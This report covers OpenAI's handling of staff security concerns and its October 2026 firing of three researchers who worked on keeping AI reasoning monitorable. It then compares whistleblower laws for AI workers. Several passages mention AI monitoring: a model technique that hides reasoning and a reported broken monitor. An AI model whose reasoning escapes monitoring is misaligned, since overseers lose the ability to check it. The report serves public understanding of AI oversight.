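Aschenbrenner thinks the real reason for his departure from OpenAI was a memo about security. In an interview summarised in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he said he had warned that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights and research secrets from espionage, especially by the Chinese government. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board. He says human resources then gave him an official warning for sharing it and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. OpenAI said in 2024 that his security concerns were not the reason for his departure.

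NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that five people told Reuters that other employees had been warning OpenAI's leaders and board about its security since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many of its projects. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security.

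These reports make Aschenbrenner's warning look more reasonable, but they don't establish why OpenAI fired him. They also give OpenAI a legitimate reason to investigate leaks more strictly, since its staff had asked for better security.

### Staff who criticised their employers publicly

Many employees have criticised AI companies publicly without any reported punishment. Earlier in 2026, nearly 100 OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The letter appeared hours after Altman announced OpenAI's own deal with the Pentagon, according to Hvylya, which relayed a report by The Atlantic. But one employee who spoke to CNN about colleagues' frustration, in a story carried by KQ2, insisted on anonymity.

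In July, more than a thousand employees of top AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher who signed it, later put the total at 1,386, which she guessed was 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers.

Two of Wang's colleagues were blunter. Mikita Balesni wrote, while working at OpenAI, that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Tomek Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but "very happy that I'm allowed to say" so. Zvi Mowshowitz collected these statements after OpenAI had fired all three.

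The letters show that a company may tolerate broad criticism, especially from a large group. They provide little evidence of how companies treat an employee who objects to a particular model. Signing a letter reveals no secrets, but that employee often needs confidential evidence and may be the only person objecting.

### OpenAI fires Korbak, Balesni and Wang

OpenAI fired the three researchers on 1 October 2026. They had been trying to preserve people's ability to monitor AI models by reading the models' written reasoning. Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper on this subject, and Wang helped write it.

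Hindustan Times reported that Korbak, OpenAI's contact for the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, told colleagues he was worried that METR wouldn't get enough access, while Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. One of the outside investigators was Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist. Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

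Balesni knew Greenblatt's work too. That summer Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid new designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel, and by August he and others at the company had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

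On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the security staff told him they suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read Greenblatt's Signal messages with the researchers. The security staff saw that some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later the company called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

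Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), he wrote that "talking to METR was my job." Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property.

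Wang says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI уволни трима изследователи заради чувствителна информация* reports that she had access for recruitment work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. All three dismissed researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

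### The researchers' letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They urged the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, make sure people could still monitor frontier models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with outside experts. They also wanted OpenAI to state clearly how employees could work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess".

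The researchers wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak later said he had heard this from people still at OpenAI, although none of them has confirmed it publicly. If he is right, OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals may matter little to a nervous employee. Someone who doesn't know which rule the researchers broke can't be sure of complying, and may avoid outside evaluators altogether.

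OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their letter. It said it had never fired anyone, including them, for raising safety concerns. The company told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

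An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company didn't object to Wang's access to the email account itself, but she didn't say what it did object to. Meanwhile, a research leader told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations.

### What remains unproved

OpenAI has not published its findings or said which rules the researchers broke. Nobody has publicly shown that any of them leaked a secret, or that OpenAI fired them for speaking about safety. Both explanations could be partly true, since a company might find a real violation but punish a persistent critic more harshly than it would another employee.

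The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated similar violations by other employees. Korbak says people throughout Silicon Valley use disappearing messages as a basic security precaution. The dismissals would look more suspicious if OpenAI's executives also used Signal for sensitive work and kept their jobs, and the company's account would be more convincing if it had fired other people for the same violations. The disappearing messages could have shown either a leak or the researchers' innocence, so the truth is harder to establish without them.

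Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's record justifies suspicion, but accepts that the company may have legal and ethical reasons to keep the details private. The board could reduce the uncertainty without publishing those details. It could ask a lawyer with no other ties to OpenAI to read the file, interview the researchers, and report whether they broke the rules and whether others had received lighter punishments.

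On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why he considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired other people for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They set a deadline of 13 November, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered publicly. When Democrats take control of the House in January, its committees will be able to subpoena documents.

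The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, and METR has hired Greenblatt. OpenAI has also made some of the rules clearer, though the limits on Apollo's contact with staff are not what the researchers wanted.

### Which disclosures the law protects

Whistleblower laws protect only certain people who report certain things to certain recipients. The table compares the main rules for AI.

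| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | To whom | Does telling an outside evaluator count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the developer's duties under the law | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate or fix the problem | No |
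| EU Whistleblower Directive, which covers the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, including former employees and contractors' staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company's internal channel or a public authority; the general public in limited circumstances | Not by itself, but a company can appoint an outside organisation to run its internal channel |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed US law) | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal regulators, the US attorney general, Congress, or someone at the company who can investigate | Unclear; perhaps if the evaluator counts as working for the company |

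SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe there is a danger, but a general fear that models are becoming harder to understand might not qualify. Staff who don't work on these risks may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected legal violations.

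Korbak's conversations with METR therefore wouldn't count as protected disclosures under SB 53. His complaints to managers about METR's access might count if he reasonably believed they revealed a danger or violation the law covers. If he sued, he would have to show that a protected complaint contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. A lawsuit could also bring the company's investigation before a judge, but none of the three researchers appears to have filed one.

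European law protects more people. It can cover contractors' staff, so it could protect an embedded evaluator's employees if they reported a breach of the AI Act to the authorities. Workers can go public if they have told the authorities and nobody takes appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. If a company punishes someone who has made a protected report, it must prove it had another reason.

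Most frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States, where engineers usually can't rely on EU employment protections. Google DeepMind is based in London, also outside the EU. British law protects workers who report dangers to health and safety or breaches of legal duties, but it sets stricter conditions for disclosures to anyone other than the employer or an official recipient.

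The proposed federal law would help people like Aschenbrenner because it specifically covers security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025, so it has the same 3 January deadline as the other bills before Congress.

Lawmakers could also protect disclosures to embedded evaluators. The engineer who told Apollo about a broken monitor could then ask Apollo's evaluators to check the logs without having to trust OpenAI not to retaliate. Developers would worry that employees might use this protection to leak secrets. To address this, the law could protect only safety-relevant disclosures to evaluators the developer has already admitted, and still require those evaluators to protect trade secrets.
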